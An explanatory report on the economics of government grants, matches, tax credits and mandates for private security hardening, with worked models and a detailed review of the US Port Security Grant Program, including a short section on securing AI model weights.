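# Public grants and cost-sharing for private security hardening

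## Why governments pay for private companies' security

Private owners run many of the ports, power plants, hospitals and chemical works that a country depends on, and they usually pay for their own fences, guards and computer security. In some industries, though, governments pay part of the cost of hardening, which means making a site, network or system harder to break into, steal from or sabotage.

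A company that runs a cruise terminal and wants $100,000 worth of security cameras can apply to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for a port security grant. Under the rules in DHS's notice inviting applications, *Fiscal Year 2026 Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)* (2026), cameras qualify and a private company pays half. The company would pay $50,000 in cash and the federal government would pay the other $50,000. The company's half is its cost share, or match, which is the part of a funded project's cost that the recipient must pay. The company then owns the cameras, uses them to guard its own building and keeps any profit the terminal makes. The economic case for the government paying half anyway depends on who would suffer from an attack.

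### The externality argument

A company deciding whether to buy protection compares the price with the loss it expects to avoid, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage to the company itself. It has little reason to count damage to anyone else. Such damage is an externality, the economic term for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. *Homeland Security and the Private Sector* (Farmer 2004), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, defines the private costs of an attack as wrecked facilities, injured workers and lost business, while the social costs also include harm to neighbours, the local environment and other firms that depend on the target.

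Suppose a company could buy security cameras for $100,000 that would lower the chance of a serious attack on its terminal by one in a thousand over their working life. If an attack would cost the company $60 million, the cameras are worth only $60,000 to it, so it will not buy them. If the same attack would cost passengers, nearby businesses and the rest of the country another $400 million, the cameras are worth $460,000 to everyone together. A grant covering half the price would lower the company's cost to $50,000, and it would buy them. DHS follows the same logic in one rule of its port grants, which lowers the private share to 25 percent when the Coast Guard officer responsible for the port certifies that a project, such as a shared camera system, benefits the whole port.

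Car theft offers a measured example of a security externality. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. The device is not visible from outside, so thieves cannot tell which cars have one and must treat every car as a risk. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied the effects of LoJack as it spread through American cities from 1986. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarises their estimate that every three devices installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year.

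Very little of that benefit went to the people who bought the device. An average theft cost about $4,000 without LoJack and $1,000 with it, because police recovered 95 percent of the stolen cars that had it. Preventing a third of a theft a year is therefore worth about $1,300, spread over all the car owners in the area. The buyer saves $3,000 only if a thief takes that car; at a theft risk of, say, 2 percent a year, the saving averages $60 a year. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the owner or the owner's insurer received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. Some insurers offered discounts for LoJack, but these were far too small to raise installations to the level that would have been best for everyone. The 50 percent fall in Boston's theft rate after LoJack arrived is weaker evidence than the per-device estimate, because it also reflects everything else that changed in the city.

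LoJack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford had an exclusive deal to install it in certain models in four states. Ford dealers advertised this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004 to measure how thefts changed. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, which offset roughly a fifth of the gain. Thefts did not clearly shift to other models, which is consistent with thieves supplying a market for parts for particular cars.

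Hidden protection therefore benefited people who didn't have it, while protection that thieves could recognise shifted some thefts onto others. Port grants mostly buy recognisable protection, such as cameras, gates and fences. This can still be worthwhile, since the Mexican program prevented far more thefts than it displaced. But hardening one terminal may shift some of the risk to another, so a government should count only the net reduction as its return.

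### Weak links, catastrophes and foreign states

Advocates of public support tend to treat three versions of the externality argument as one, but the versions lead to different conclusions about how much the public should pay and to whom.

In connected systems, a firm's safety depends on its neighbours' precautions. *Interdependent Security* (Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag, 2002) illustrates this with the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. The bomb was in a bag that had been checked with another airline and then transferred to Pan Am. An airline that screens all its own bags can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to screen, so it has less reason to screen. Computer networks have the same problem, since an intruder who gets into one machine can reach the rest.

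An airline's incentive to screen bags can depend on whether other airlines screen theirs. In a simple example, two airlines would each lose $100 million from a bombing. Without screening, each has a 20 percent chance of losing a plane to a bag it checked itself and a further 20 percent chance of losing one to a bag from the other airline. These risks are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. Screening its own bags costs an airline $18 million. If the other airline screens, this removes a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million, which is worth $20 million, more than the cost. If the other airline does not screen, there is a 20 percent chance of losing the plane anyway, so screening is worth only $16 million and no longer justifies its cost. Either both airlines screen or neither does, and both are much better off if they screen. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal,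 2003) proves that identical firms face this all-or-nothing pattern across a wide range of costs and risks.

The remedy in such a case can be cheap. A subsidy of a little over $2 million to one of the two airlines makes screening worthwhile for it whatever the other does, and the other then follows at its own expense. Heal and colleagues call this tipping and suggest that governments concentrate on the few firms whose choices sway the rest. The weak-link version of the argument therefore supports modest, targeted help, but not paying half of everybody's costs indefinitely.

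The second version concerns harm so large that the company could never pay for it. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cost private parties more than $2 billion. Farmer compared this with a Sandia National Laboratories estimate of 75,000 deaths within a year and about $200 billion in costs from an extreme accident at a reactor near Philadelphia, assuming a full release of nuclear material, the worst possible weather and no emergency response. Such estimates are shaky. When another laboratory estimated that a severe spent-fuel accident could cause up to 20,000 cancer deaths, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, called the assumed release unreasonably large. But the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Orszag (2003) pointed out in *Statement of Peter R. Orszag to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*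 that bankruptcy caps what owners can lose. Once an attack is bad enough to bankrupt the company, its owners gain nothing more from preventing one ten times worse, even if prevention is cheap.

Orszag added the case of dangerous materials. A thief who steals explosives from a chemical plant, or a pathogen from a laboratory, can use them in another city, and the plant or laboratory bears almost none of the losses. Displacement is much less of a worry here, because locks that keep a pathogen from terrorists reduce the overall risk of catastrophe, whereas a fence around one office tower may only shift the attack to another tower.

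This version does not cover every industry that asks for help. Farmer expected that attacks on the electricity or food supply would cost the national economy fairly little, because both industries already prepare for storms, equipment failures and contamination.

The third version of the argument concerns attacks by foreign states, and is as much about who is responsible for defence as about spillovers. Shipping companies are not expected to buy their own air defences. Orszag compared a major terrorist attack to an invasion because both damage the whole nation's sovereignty. American nuclear regulation divides responsibility in a similar way. Under the NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a company seeking a licence to build a reactor need not design it to withstand attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government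 or some other person.

Each side can use the argument to wait for the other to act. *Sharing the Watch*, by Donahue and Zeckhauser, describes owners who regard war as the government's business and expect it to provide most of the protection, and officials who think the same owners have enough reason to protect their valuable assets themselves. It is also hard to divide a bill by type of attacker, because a lock that slows down a foreign agent also keeps out burglars, and the company would have wanted some lock anyway.

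### Model weights and the five security levels

All three versions have come up again in the debate over companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because of what a thief could take from them. A trained AI model consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer arrives at through costly training. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The research organisation RAND called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

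- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for an easy opportunity.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of capable states.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels are becoming working standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a first set of requirements for the highest level. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included that work and a RAND standard for SL3. Companies do not publish which level they have reached, so their current position is harder to establish. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier AI developers, the companies building the most capable models, were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

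A developer has strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing its model weights, so some of its security spending is ordinary business spending. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* accepts this but argues that companies bear only a fraction of the possible harm. In its example of sabotage, a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which does not reduce the developer's peacetime profits. The paper also argues that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Whether taxpayers should pay for the additional security at very rich companies is a separate and harder dispute.

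### Forms of support

An externality gives the government a reason to act, but not necessarily to pay. A regulator can order a company to install cameras and leave its owners and customers to bear the cost. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies behind them had all concluded that market forces would not produce enough protection, so they set common standards, checked compliance and enforced them. Orszag preferred minimum standards combined with compulsory insurance and private inspections. He worried that subsidies would encourage needlessly expensive equipment and lobbying over what qualifies, and he doubted that it was fair to charge the whole population.

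Governments that decide to help can do so in several ways, one of which uses no taxpayer money.

| Form of support | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers, up to the whole approved cost | Before or during the project |
| Matching grant | Taxpayers and the recipient, in fixed shares | As the project goes ahead |
| Payment tied to performance | Taxpayers | After the recipient meets a set standard; a penalty for failing it may come later |
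| Tax credit | Taxpayers, through tax the government does not collect | After the company has spent the money and filed its return |
| Regulated rate | The company's customers, through their bills | Over years, once a regulator accepts the cost |
| In-kind help | Taxpayers, through land, guards, computing or expertise | For as long as the help lasts |

Electric utilities usually fund security through the prices that regulators let them charge. Farmer noted that American utilities recover the cost of keeping supply reliable this way. Proposals for AI emphasize in-kind help, partly because governments have things that a company cannot easily buy. Mitch and colleagues listed, among other options, giving developers wider access to government penetration testing, in which official teams try to break in, and to government vetting of staff.

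### Additionality and crowding out

Orszag's most important objection for judging any of these forms is that a subsidy may go to firms that would have bought the protection anyway. Additionality is the security that would not have existed without the subsidy. Crowding out is the opposite, in which public money replaces what the recipient would have spent itself.

How much security a grant adds depends on what the company would have spent without it. In the cruise terminal example above, an attack would have cost the company $60 million and the cameras were worth $60,000 to it, so it bought the $100,000 system only because of the $50,000 grant. If an attack would instead cost the company $120 million, the cameras would be worth $120,000 to it and it would pay the full $100,000 without help. The government's $50,000 would then buy the public no extra security. An intermediate case is a company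 that would have spent $60,000 on a smaller system. With the grant, it installs the full $100,000 system, so the public's $50,000 adds $40,000 of protection and replaces $10,000 of the company's own money.

The second case can occur even when the harm to outsiders would be enormous, because the company's own stake may already be large enough to make it buy the security. An official cannot tell the three cases apart by visiting the terminal, since the cameras look the same in each. The cases differ in what the company would have done without the grant. The company knows this best, but it has a strong incentive to say that it needed the money.

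## How a company responds to a security subsidy

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a profit-seeking company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. We can use their model to calculate how much security the same imaginary company would buy under each form of support, and who would pay for it.

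### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb describe the company's situation with five quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the money the company loses if a breach occurs.
- t is the probability that someone attacks.
- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
- z is the company's additional security spending.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds once the company has spent z.

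They hold t constant and write L for t × λ, so the expected loss before any new spending is v × L. The net benefit of spending z is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

This result depends on several assumptions. Each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before it, and with enough money the company can bring the probability as close to zero as it wants. The company can buy any amount of security, with no fixed starting cost. Its spending can reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but not the chance that one happens. It decides once, for a single period. It is also risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a certain loss of $1 million as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million.

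Take a company that would lose $400 million in a breach. Following *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, let v cover both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds, and set it at 25 percent for the year. If the company spends z million dollars, the probability of a breach falls to 0.25/(1 + z), one of the simplest formulas that Gordon and Loeb's assumptions allow. In millions of dollars, the company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

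400 × 0.25/(1 + z) + z = 100/(1 + z) + z

Spending plus expected loss is lowest where 100/(1 + z)² = 1, so 1 + z = 10 and z = 9. Spending $9 million cuts the chance of a breach to 2.5 percent and the expected loss from $100 million to $10 million. Another $1 million would reduce the expected loss by only about $910,000, so the company stops at $9 million.

The company spends much less than the $100 million it expects to lose without protection. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of breach formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37 percent of that expected loss. For the formula used here, the ceiling is 25 percent. A company may therefore reasonably leave some risk in place, because removing it could cost more than it saves.

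### Adding other people's losses

*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a study for DHS by Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, extends the model to include externalities, the losses that a breach causes to other firms, organisations and individuals. The company still bases its spending only on its own loss, L, while the best amount for society depends on both losses. Interviews with executives confirmed that they gave little or no weight to externalities when they set security budgets.

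Suppose a breach of the imaginary company would also cost outsiders $3,200 million, bringing the total loss to $3,600 million. Without protection, society's expected loss is a quarter of that, or $900 million. The best spending for society, z, satisfies 900/(1 + z)² = 1, so z = 29.

The company therefore spends $20 million too little. Spending that extra $20 million would cut everyone's combined expected loss from $90 million to $30 million, and outsiders would receive about $53 million of that $60 million benefit. Total losses are nine times the company's own, but the best level of spending is only about three times what the company spends now, because each additional million reduces losses by less than the one before.

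An AI developer may spend too little on safety even for its own customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, used the same mathematical form to model accidents such as a chatbot giving a travel agency's customers unqualified legal advice. The agency bears the cost of the accident, and the model's developer collects a fee. Tsoy found that the developer may underinvest in safety because the fee does not capture all the value its investment creates. The result concerns everyday accidents, not theft or catastrophe, but the gap in incentives is similar.

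### Grants, matches, credits and mandates compared

Suppose a company has planned $9 million of security work and the government then gives it $9 million to do that work. The company spends the public money and keeps its own $9 million for other uses, so total spending on security stays at $9 million.

A $20 million grant that the company must spend on security works better. The grant buys more protection than the company would have bought itself, and spending another million of its own money would save the company only about $220,000, so it adds nothing. Total spending rises by $11 million to $20 million, and the other $9 million of the grant replaces money the company would have spent anyway. Reaching the social optimum with a simple grant would take the full $29 million.

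Under a match, the government pays a share s of every dollar and the company pays the rest. The company now minimises 100/(1 + z) + (1 − s)z, which gives:

(1 + z)² = 100/(1 − s)

If the government pays half, (1 + z)² = 200 and z is about 13.1, so each side pays about $6.6 million. The company's own spending falls from $9 million to $6.6 million, even though the programme requires it to pay half. The public's $6.6 million adds $4.1 million of security and replaces $2.4 million that the company would have spent anyway.

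To raise the company's spending to $29 million, the government's share s must satisfy 900 = 100/(1 − s), so s = 8/9. Outsiders also bear 8/9 of the total loss, $3,200 million out of $3,600 million. The company therefore pays the same share of security spending as it bears of the loss, and so chooses the amount that is best for everyone. But the government pays 8/9 of the full $29 million, or $25.8 million, to obtain $20 million of additional security.

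An incremental credit avoids most of this leakage because it covers only spending above a baseline. If the government pays 8/9 of everything above $9 million, each additional million costs the company the same as under the full match, so it again spends $29 million. The government pays 8/9 of $20 million, or $17.8 million.

An all-or-nothing contract could be cheaper still. If the company spends $29 million, its spending and remaining expected loss total $32.3 million, compared with $19 million if it stays at $9 million. It would therefore agree to spend the $29 million for a payment slightly above the $13.3 million difference, provided that it received nothing for spending less.

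Finally, the government could order the company to spend $29 million. The treasury would pay only for inspection, while the company would spend $20 million more and recover $6.7 million of that through a reduction in its own expected loss. Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for AI and expected government-enforced standards to produce the most security but also to place the heaviest burden on industry. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict one may reduce profits enough to drive the developer out of the market.

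| Instrument | Total security spending | Company pays | Government pays | Added security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant of 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Grant of 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| 50% match | 13.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 8/9 match on all spending | 29 | 3.2 | 25.8 | 20 |
| 8/9 credit above 9 | 29 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 20 |
| All-or-nothing payment | 29 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
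| Mandate | 29 | 29 | 0 | 20 |

*Millions of dollars, rounded.*

A subsidy can be worth its cost even if it crowds out some of the company's own spending. The 8/9 match is the most expensive way in the table to reach 29, but it saves outsiders an expected $53 million for $25.8 million of public money. The part of that public money that replaces the company's own spending is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. A government might accept that transfer if it had no cheaper way to get the security, but if it knows the company's numbers, it can reach 29 for less with the credit, the all-or-nothing payment or the mandate.

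### When the government cannot see the baseline

The incremental credit works well only if the government knows that the company would have spent $9 million without it. If an official sets the baseline at $5 million, the credit costs $3.6 million more and adds no security. Setting the baseline too high is worse, because above $14 million the company would have to buy so much unsubsidised security before earning any credit that it does better to ignore the offer and keep spending $9 million.

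Last year's spending is an obvious substitute for what a company would have spent without the subsidy, but companies also change their plans for other reasons. Gordon and colleagues studied four firms that had suffered major breaches, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, and found that firms raised security spending sharply after a breach. JPMorgan was spending about $250 million a year on security in 2014, when hackers broke in. Its chief executive then said the bank would probably double this within about five years. A 50 percent credit on spending above the 2014 level would eventually have paid the bank $125 million a year for an increase it had announced without any subsidy.

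A company that expects a credit can also lower its own baseline. Suppose the imaginary company learns that next year the government will pay 8/9 of any spending above this year's level. Every million it cuts this year earns it an extra $890,000 next year, so a million dollars of security now effectively costs it $1.89 million. Its best spending level now satisfies (1 + z)² = 100/1.89, so it cuts this year's spending from $9 million to about $6.3 million, most easily by putting off purchases until the credit begins. The government's bill rises to $20.2 million, and outsiders' expected losses this year rise from $80 million to $110 million.

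If the baseline rises each year with the company's spending, the incentive weakens further, because spending more this year makes next year's credit harder to earn. The proposed tax credit for AI security would face the same problems.

Grants can also delay security work. If a grant pays only for projects begun after the award, a company has a reason to postpone work it could do this year. Many companies already have a reason to wait, since they may learn whether a threat is real before they pay to stop it. Gordon and colleagues call this a wait-and-see approach, and the prospect of public money makes waiting more attractive.

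Asking companies what they would do does not reliably solve the problem. Gordon and colleagues sent about 2,000 questionnaires to senior executives and received 171 usable replies. The executives rated cost sharing, grants and tax incentives as the measures most likely to make their firms spend more, and gave low ratings to technical assistance and information sharing. These ratings are useful evidence of which programmes companies would join, but weak evidence that subsidies would increase total security spending, because a company that would use the money to replace its own spending also has reason to prefer financial support.

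### Fungible money and scarce staff

Money is fungible, meaning that a dollar received for one purpose frees a dollar for another. An official might refuse to fund the company's planned work and offer $9 million for a new monitoring centre instead. If the centre does the same job as the planned work, the company can accept it and cancel its own plan. Spending a million of its own on top of the grant would save the company only $910,000, so it adds nothing and total spending is still $9 million. Grant rules often forbid supplanting, the replacement of money already budgeted for the same purpose, but an inspector cannot detect it by looking at the monitoring centre or the cruise terminal's cameras.

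Subsidies can even reduce security if they reward only what officials can measure. Gordon and colleagues give the example of prompt software updates, which a government can verify, and software quality, which it often cannot. Suppose a company spends x million dollars on updates and y million on quality, and its chance of a breach is 0.25/[(1 + x)(1 + y)]. With a fixed budget of $8 million, the chance is lowest, at 1 percent, when the company spends $4 million on each. If the government makes the company spend $7 million on updates, only $1 million remains for quality, and the chance rises to about 1.6 percent.

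The outcome improves if the company is willing to increase its budget. With the same $400 million at stake, it would spend about $2.5 million on quality in addition to the required $7 million, and the chance of a breach would fall to about 0.9 percent. A rule or subsidy aimed at one measure therefore works best when the company can increase its budget, or when officials know it was neglecting that measure.

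Even when a subsidy is spent entirely on new security, it may buy less than expected because experienced security staff are scarce. If many companies receive subsidies at once, they compete for the same people and push up prices. Suppose the price of security work rises by 20 percent. Under the 8/9 match, the company then buys $26.4 million of security, measured at the old prices, instead of $29 million, while the government's bill rises from $25.8 million to $28.1 million. A similar company without a subsidy also pays the higher price, and cuts its security from $9 million to about $8.1 million, again at the old prices. Over several years, higher pay should lead more people to train as specialists, so the problem is most serious for a large programme that must spend its money quickly.

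### When one company's security changes another's incentive

An intruder may also reach the imaginary company through a supplier. Let r be the chance that a breach at the supplier causes the same $400 million loss. Heal and colleagues assume that a disaster can happen only once, so a company's own precautions matter only if the disaster has not already come from elsewhere. The company then chooses its spending, z million dollars, so that (1 + z)² = 100(1 − r). If r is 36 percent, it spends $7 million. If public money secures the supplier and brings r close to zero, the company raises its own spending to $9 million, even though it received none of the subsidy.

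How much a company benefits from protecting itself depends on how harm spreads. In Heal and colleagues' airline model, a bomb in an unscreened bag can destroy only one plane, so an airline that screens its own bags never faces more than a 63 percent chance of disaster from other airlines' bags, however many of those airlines don't screen. On a computer network where one infected machine can infect all the others, the benefit of protecting one more machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Subsidising a few owners may then achieve little unless the programme also reaches most of the machines that could infect theirs.

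One company's protection can also make others less willing to pay for their own. Heal and colleagues compare this with vaccination, where a person has little reason to get vaccinated if everyone else already has. A company that relies on free software has a similar incentive to let somebody else pay to fix the software's flaws. If protection instead diverts attackers to another target, that target has more reason to spend. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends both the original Gordon-Loeb model and the version with externalities to cover diverted attacks and shared defences.

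Companies might try to solve the problem themselves by paying the companies whose security protects them. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) proved that no system of taxes and payments can always achieve the best level of security, keep participation voluntary and balance its budget, because a company that refuses to join still benefits from everyone else's precautions. In some cases, a government that wants the best outcome must therefore either add public money or compel companies to take part.

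### Where the model fits badly

Security also wears out, which a one-period model doesn't capture. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assume that defences lose value as technology changes and that each attack makes another more likely soon afterwards. They found that a company does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by following a fixed plan. A one-off grant suits these conditions poorly. If defences lost 20 percent of their value each year, $29 million of protection would be worth about $15 million after three years unless someone paid to renew it.

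The model fits attacks by foreign states worst. Gordon and Loeb wrote that it was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or catastrophic losses. They also treated the probability of an attack as fixed, but a state can choose targets based on the value of their information, attack repeatedly and change its methods when one fails.

Companies also have little evidence for estimating the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. Developers cannot tell from this whether security has been good or thefts have gone undetected, and they lack the classified intelligence that might help them find out.

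A company that a state attacker is almost certain to breach may also have little reason to start defending itself. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of formulas, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company does best by spending nothing more on it. In their example with $400,000 at stake, this happens once the chance of a successful attack exceeds about 70 percent.

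Defences against states also tend to require large investments that are hard to split up. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes securing model weights against the most capable adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. A partly secured facility may provide almost no protection against a state, so a small subsidy may have no effect.

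Suppose the only useful defence costs $120 million and cuts the chance of a breach from 25 percent to 5 percent. It is worth $80 million to the company and $720 million to everyone together. A 30 percent match leaves the company paying $84 million, so it declines. A 35 percent match lowers its share to $78 million, and it buys the defence. The government's $42 million then adds $120 million of security spending. But if the same defence cost only $70 million, the company would have bought it without help, and every dollar of the match would replace the company's own money.

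## Port and transit security grants

Congress first paid for port security in January 2002, four months after September 11, when it gave the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) $93 million for competitive grants to critical seaports. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Port Security Grant Program* (2005), Congress wanted the money to pay for security work that nobody at the ports was doing yet, rather than replace money that ports were already spending.

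This became the Port Security Grant Program, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, now runs with help from the Coast Guard. By DHS's count, the program has awarded about $3.47 billion through roughly 5,300 grants. Auditors have examined it repeatedly, leaving a long record of whom it paid and for what.

### The early rounds, without a match

TSA awarded the first $92 million in port security grants in June 2002, mostly for improvements such as fences, gates and cameras. Later that year Congress passed the Maritime Transportation Security Act, which requires port facilities and vessels to follow security plans. The act also authorised grants to offset the cost, but Congress did not fund them and kept funding TSA's programme instead. A terminal owner could therefore ask TSA to pay for work that the law was about to require. Such a grant may speed up the work, but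 it adds lasting protection only if the owner would otherwise have ignored the law.

Private companies received 10 percent of the grant money in the first round, 34 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third. They did not have to pay a share of the cost or pass an income test, and the programme did not assess whether a project was a normal cost of doing business.

The DHS Office of Inspector General found that several grants appeared to help pay ordinary business costs. A luxury casino, hotel and spa complex received more than $25,000 for cameras and alarms, although it already had both and local reviewers had ranked its project last of 61. Another company received more than $55,000 for badges, lighting and cameras at a gas storage site, although its parent had already agreed to sell the gas division, including the site, for $115 million.

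These examples show that the companies could afford the work, but not that they would have done it without a grant. The gas site had no lighting around it when its owner applied. A grant adds the most when a company can easily afford lighting but decides it isn't worth the money.

Grants for preventing theft are better evidence of crowding out, because a terminal and its customers already have good reason to stop thieves. One recipient, at a port that handled only cars, got more than $1 million for reinforced crash barriers that local reviewers considered mainly an anti-theft measure. The grant came from a separate $75 million that DHS awarded in 2003. DHS first chose 14 port areas and a sum for each, then looked for projects that added up to that sum among applications that TSA had not funded. National reviewers had already decided that 82 of the 86 chosen projects did not merit funding.

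Poor selection affected public and private projects to a similar degree. The office's figures for the second and third rounds imply that about 21 percent of the money for private projects, and 18 percent of the money for public ones, went to projects that national reviewers had ranked below average or worse. Officials were under pressure to spend all the money Congress had provided, but recipients were much slower to spend it. By September 2004 they had used only 21 percent of the $515 million awarded in the first three rounds and the separate 2003 programme.

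The office recommended that DHS decide whether to fund private projects. If DHS continued to fund them, the office said, it should screen out normal business expenses, apply an income test or a cost-benefit analysis, and consider favouring joint applications from companies and public bodies. By fiscal year 2006 the programme required a match of 25 percent from public applicants and 50 percent from private ones. A match requires a company to pay part of the cost, but not to show that it needs the grant.

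### One application, step by step

Suppose the owner of the cruise terminal described earlier applies for its $100,000 camera system. Under DHS's 2026 rules, the terminal must comply with federal maritime security regulations and be covered by an Area Maritime Security Plan. Local officials and companies draw up this plan with the Coast Guard to protect the whole port. A company that sells security services to ports cannot apply. The owner may submit one application in each port area, with up to five projects, and must promise in advance to pay its share of the cost.

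The scoring comes next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reconstructed the method used for fiscal year 2024 in GAO's *Port Security* (2025). It has five steps:

1. A local team led by the Coast Guard rates the project from 0 to 9 against each of six national goals and each of the port's three most serious threats. The goals include cybersecurity, training and the protection of crowded places. The threats might include an attack on a ferry or a release of toxic chemicals.
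2. The team combines these ratings into a national-goals score, which counts for 60 percent, and a local-vulnerability score, which counts for 40 percent. If the project would benefit the whole port, the result rises by 10 percent.
3. A national panel checks that the project is eligible and raises its score by 20 percent if it mainly addresses one of that year's national priorities. In 2024 these were cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places. The result is the project's effectiveness score, from 0 to 100.
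4. FEMA gives every port area a terrorism risk score from 1 to 100, which it calculates by multiplying measures of threat, vulnerability and consequence.
5. FEMA multiplies the effectiveness score by the risk score and ranks all the projects in the country by the result.

The multiplication in the last step largely determines who wins grants. The example below uses invented numbers to compare an excellent shared camera system in a quiet river port with a poorly justified fence in a major seaport. The local team's scores are converted to a scale of 100.

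| Step | Cameras in a low-risk port | Fence in a high-risk port |
|---|---|---|
| National-goals score | 70 | 10 |
| Local-vulnerability score | 75 | 5 |
| Weighted average (60/40) | 72 | 8 |
| After 10% port-wide bonus | 79.2 | no bonus |
| After 20% national-priority bonus | 95 | no bonus |
| Port area's risk score | 1.2 | 60 |
| Final project score | 114 | 480 |

The fence project easily outscores the camera project, which would have scored only 120 even if it were perfect. The actual results were similar. GAO found that 79 of the 131 port areas had risk scores of 1.26 or less in 2024, too low for any project there to win funding on its score. Meanwhile, projects with effectiveness scores as low as 7 received money in New Orleans and San Francisco.

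Multiplying by risk would be reasonable if the effectiveness score measured the share of a port's risk that a project removes. The fence would then remove 8 percent of 60, or 4.8 units of risk, and the cameras 95 percent of 1.2, or about 1.1 units, so the fence would rightly rank higher. But the score measures only how well a project fits a list of goals and threats. The formula also leaves out the project's cost and whether the applicant would go ahead without the grant.

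FEMA softens the results by capping the total that each of the highest-risk port areas can receive and, once an area reaches its cap, giving the money to the next-best project elsewhere. The 2024 cap for New York and New Jersey was $16.5 million. Los Angeles and Long Beach had a cap of $8.6 million and enough applicants to exceed it, so a project there needed an effectiveness score of at least 26. New Orleans and San Francisco did not have enough recommended projects to reach their caps, so weaker projects there received funding.

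FEMA also sets aside 5 percent of the money, $4.5 million in 2024, for very effective projects in lower-risk areas. It began doing this in 2021 after the Coast Guard complained that such projects rarely won grants. The number of port areas receiving money rose from 45 in 2020 to 73 in 2021. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final decision on every award, but officials said the Secretary generally accepts FEMA's recommendations.

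The official announcement did not mention the 60/40 weights, the multiplication by risk or the set-aside, even though federal regulations require agencies to publish all their criteria. FEMA officials told GAO they had not known about the requirement. In March 2026 FEMA promised to publish the criteria and weights in its next announcement and to finish reviewing the whole scoring process by September, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

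### The match and its waivers

A private cruise terminal that wins a port security grant for cameras pays half the cost, or a quarter if the Coast Guard certifies that the project benefits the whole port. A port authority, a city police department or a nonprofit pays a quarter in either case. DHS does not accept money from other federal grants as part of the match, and it generally excludes routine operating costs. If the cameras cost more than planned, the terminal pays the difference.

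An award needs no match if its projects cost $25,000 or less in total. A private company therefore pays nothing toward a $25,000 project but $13,000 toward a $26,000 one. DHS adds up everything an applicant receives in a port area, so splitting a large project into smaller ones does not avoid the match. There is also no match for training police officers, firefighters and other public safety staff to enforce security zones around ships and terminals.

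The rules do not require a recipient to maintain its previous security spending. DHS lists this requirement, called maintenance of effort, as "not applicable". Unless another grant condition prevented it, the terminal could therefore pay its $50,000 share from money it had already budgeted for cameras and spend the rest of that budget on something else.

Congress waived the matching requirement for the 2010 and 2011 rounds and for an extra round in 2009, so rounds with and without a match can be roughly compared. At the time, FEMA gave each of the highest-risk port areas a fixed sum and let local officials and companies choose the projects. GAO's *Port Security Grant Program* (2011) found that 21.8 percent of these areas' money from rounds with a match had not yet been assigned to any project. The figure for the 2010 round was 3.5 percent, although that money had been available for less time.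 In 8 of the 11 port areas GAO studied, grant managers reported weaker demand when applicants had to pay a share.

A match would not necessarily have stopped a fifth of the projects, because several rounds were open at once and applicants could choose the grants that didn't require one. One port area received requests for twice its 2011 allocation while more than $9 million from 2008 and 2009 sat unused. The recession had also made it harder for applicants to raise their share of the cost, and slow approval of the ports' overall security plans had delayed the earlier rounds.

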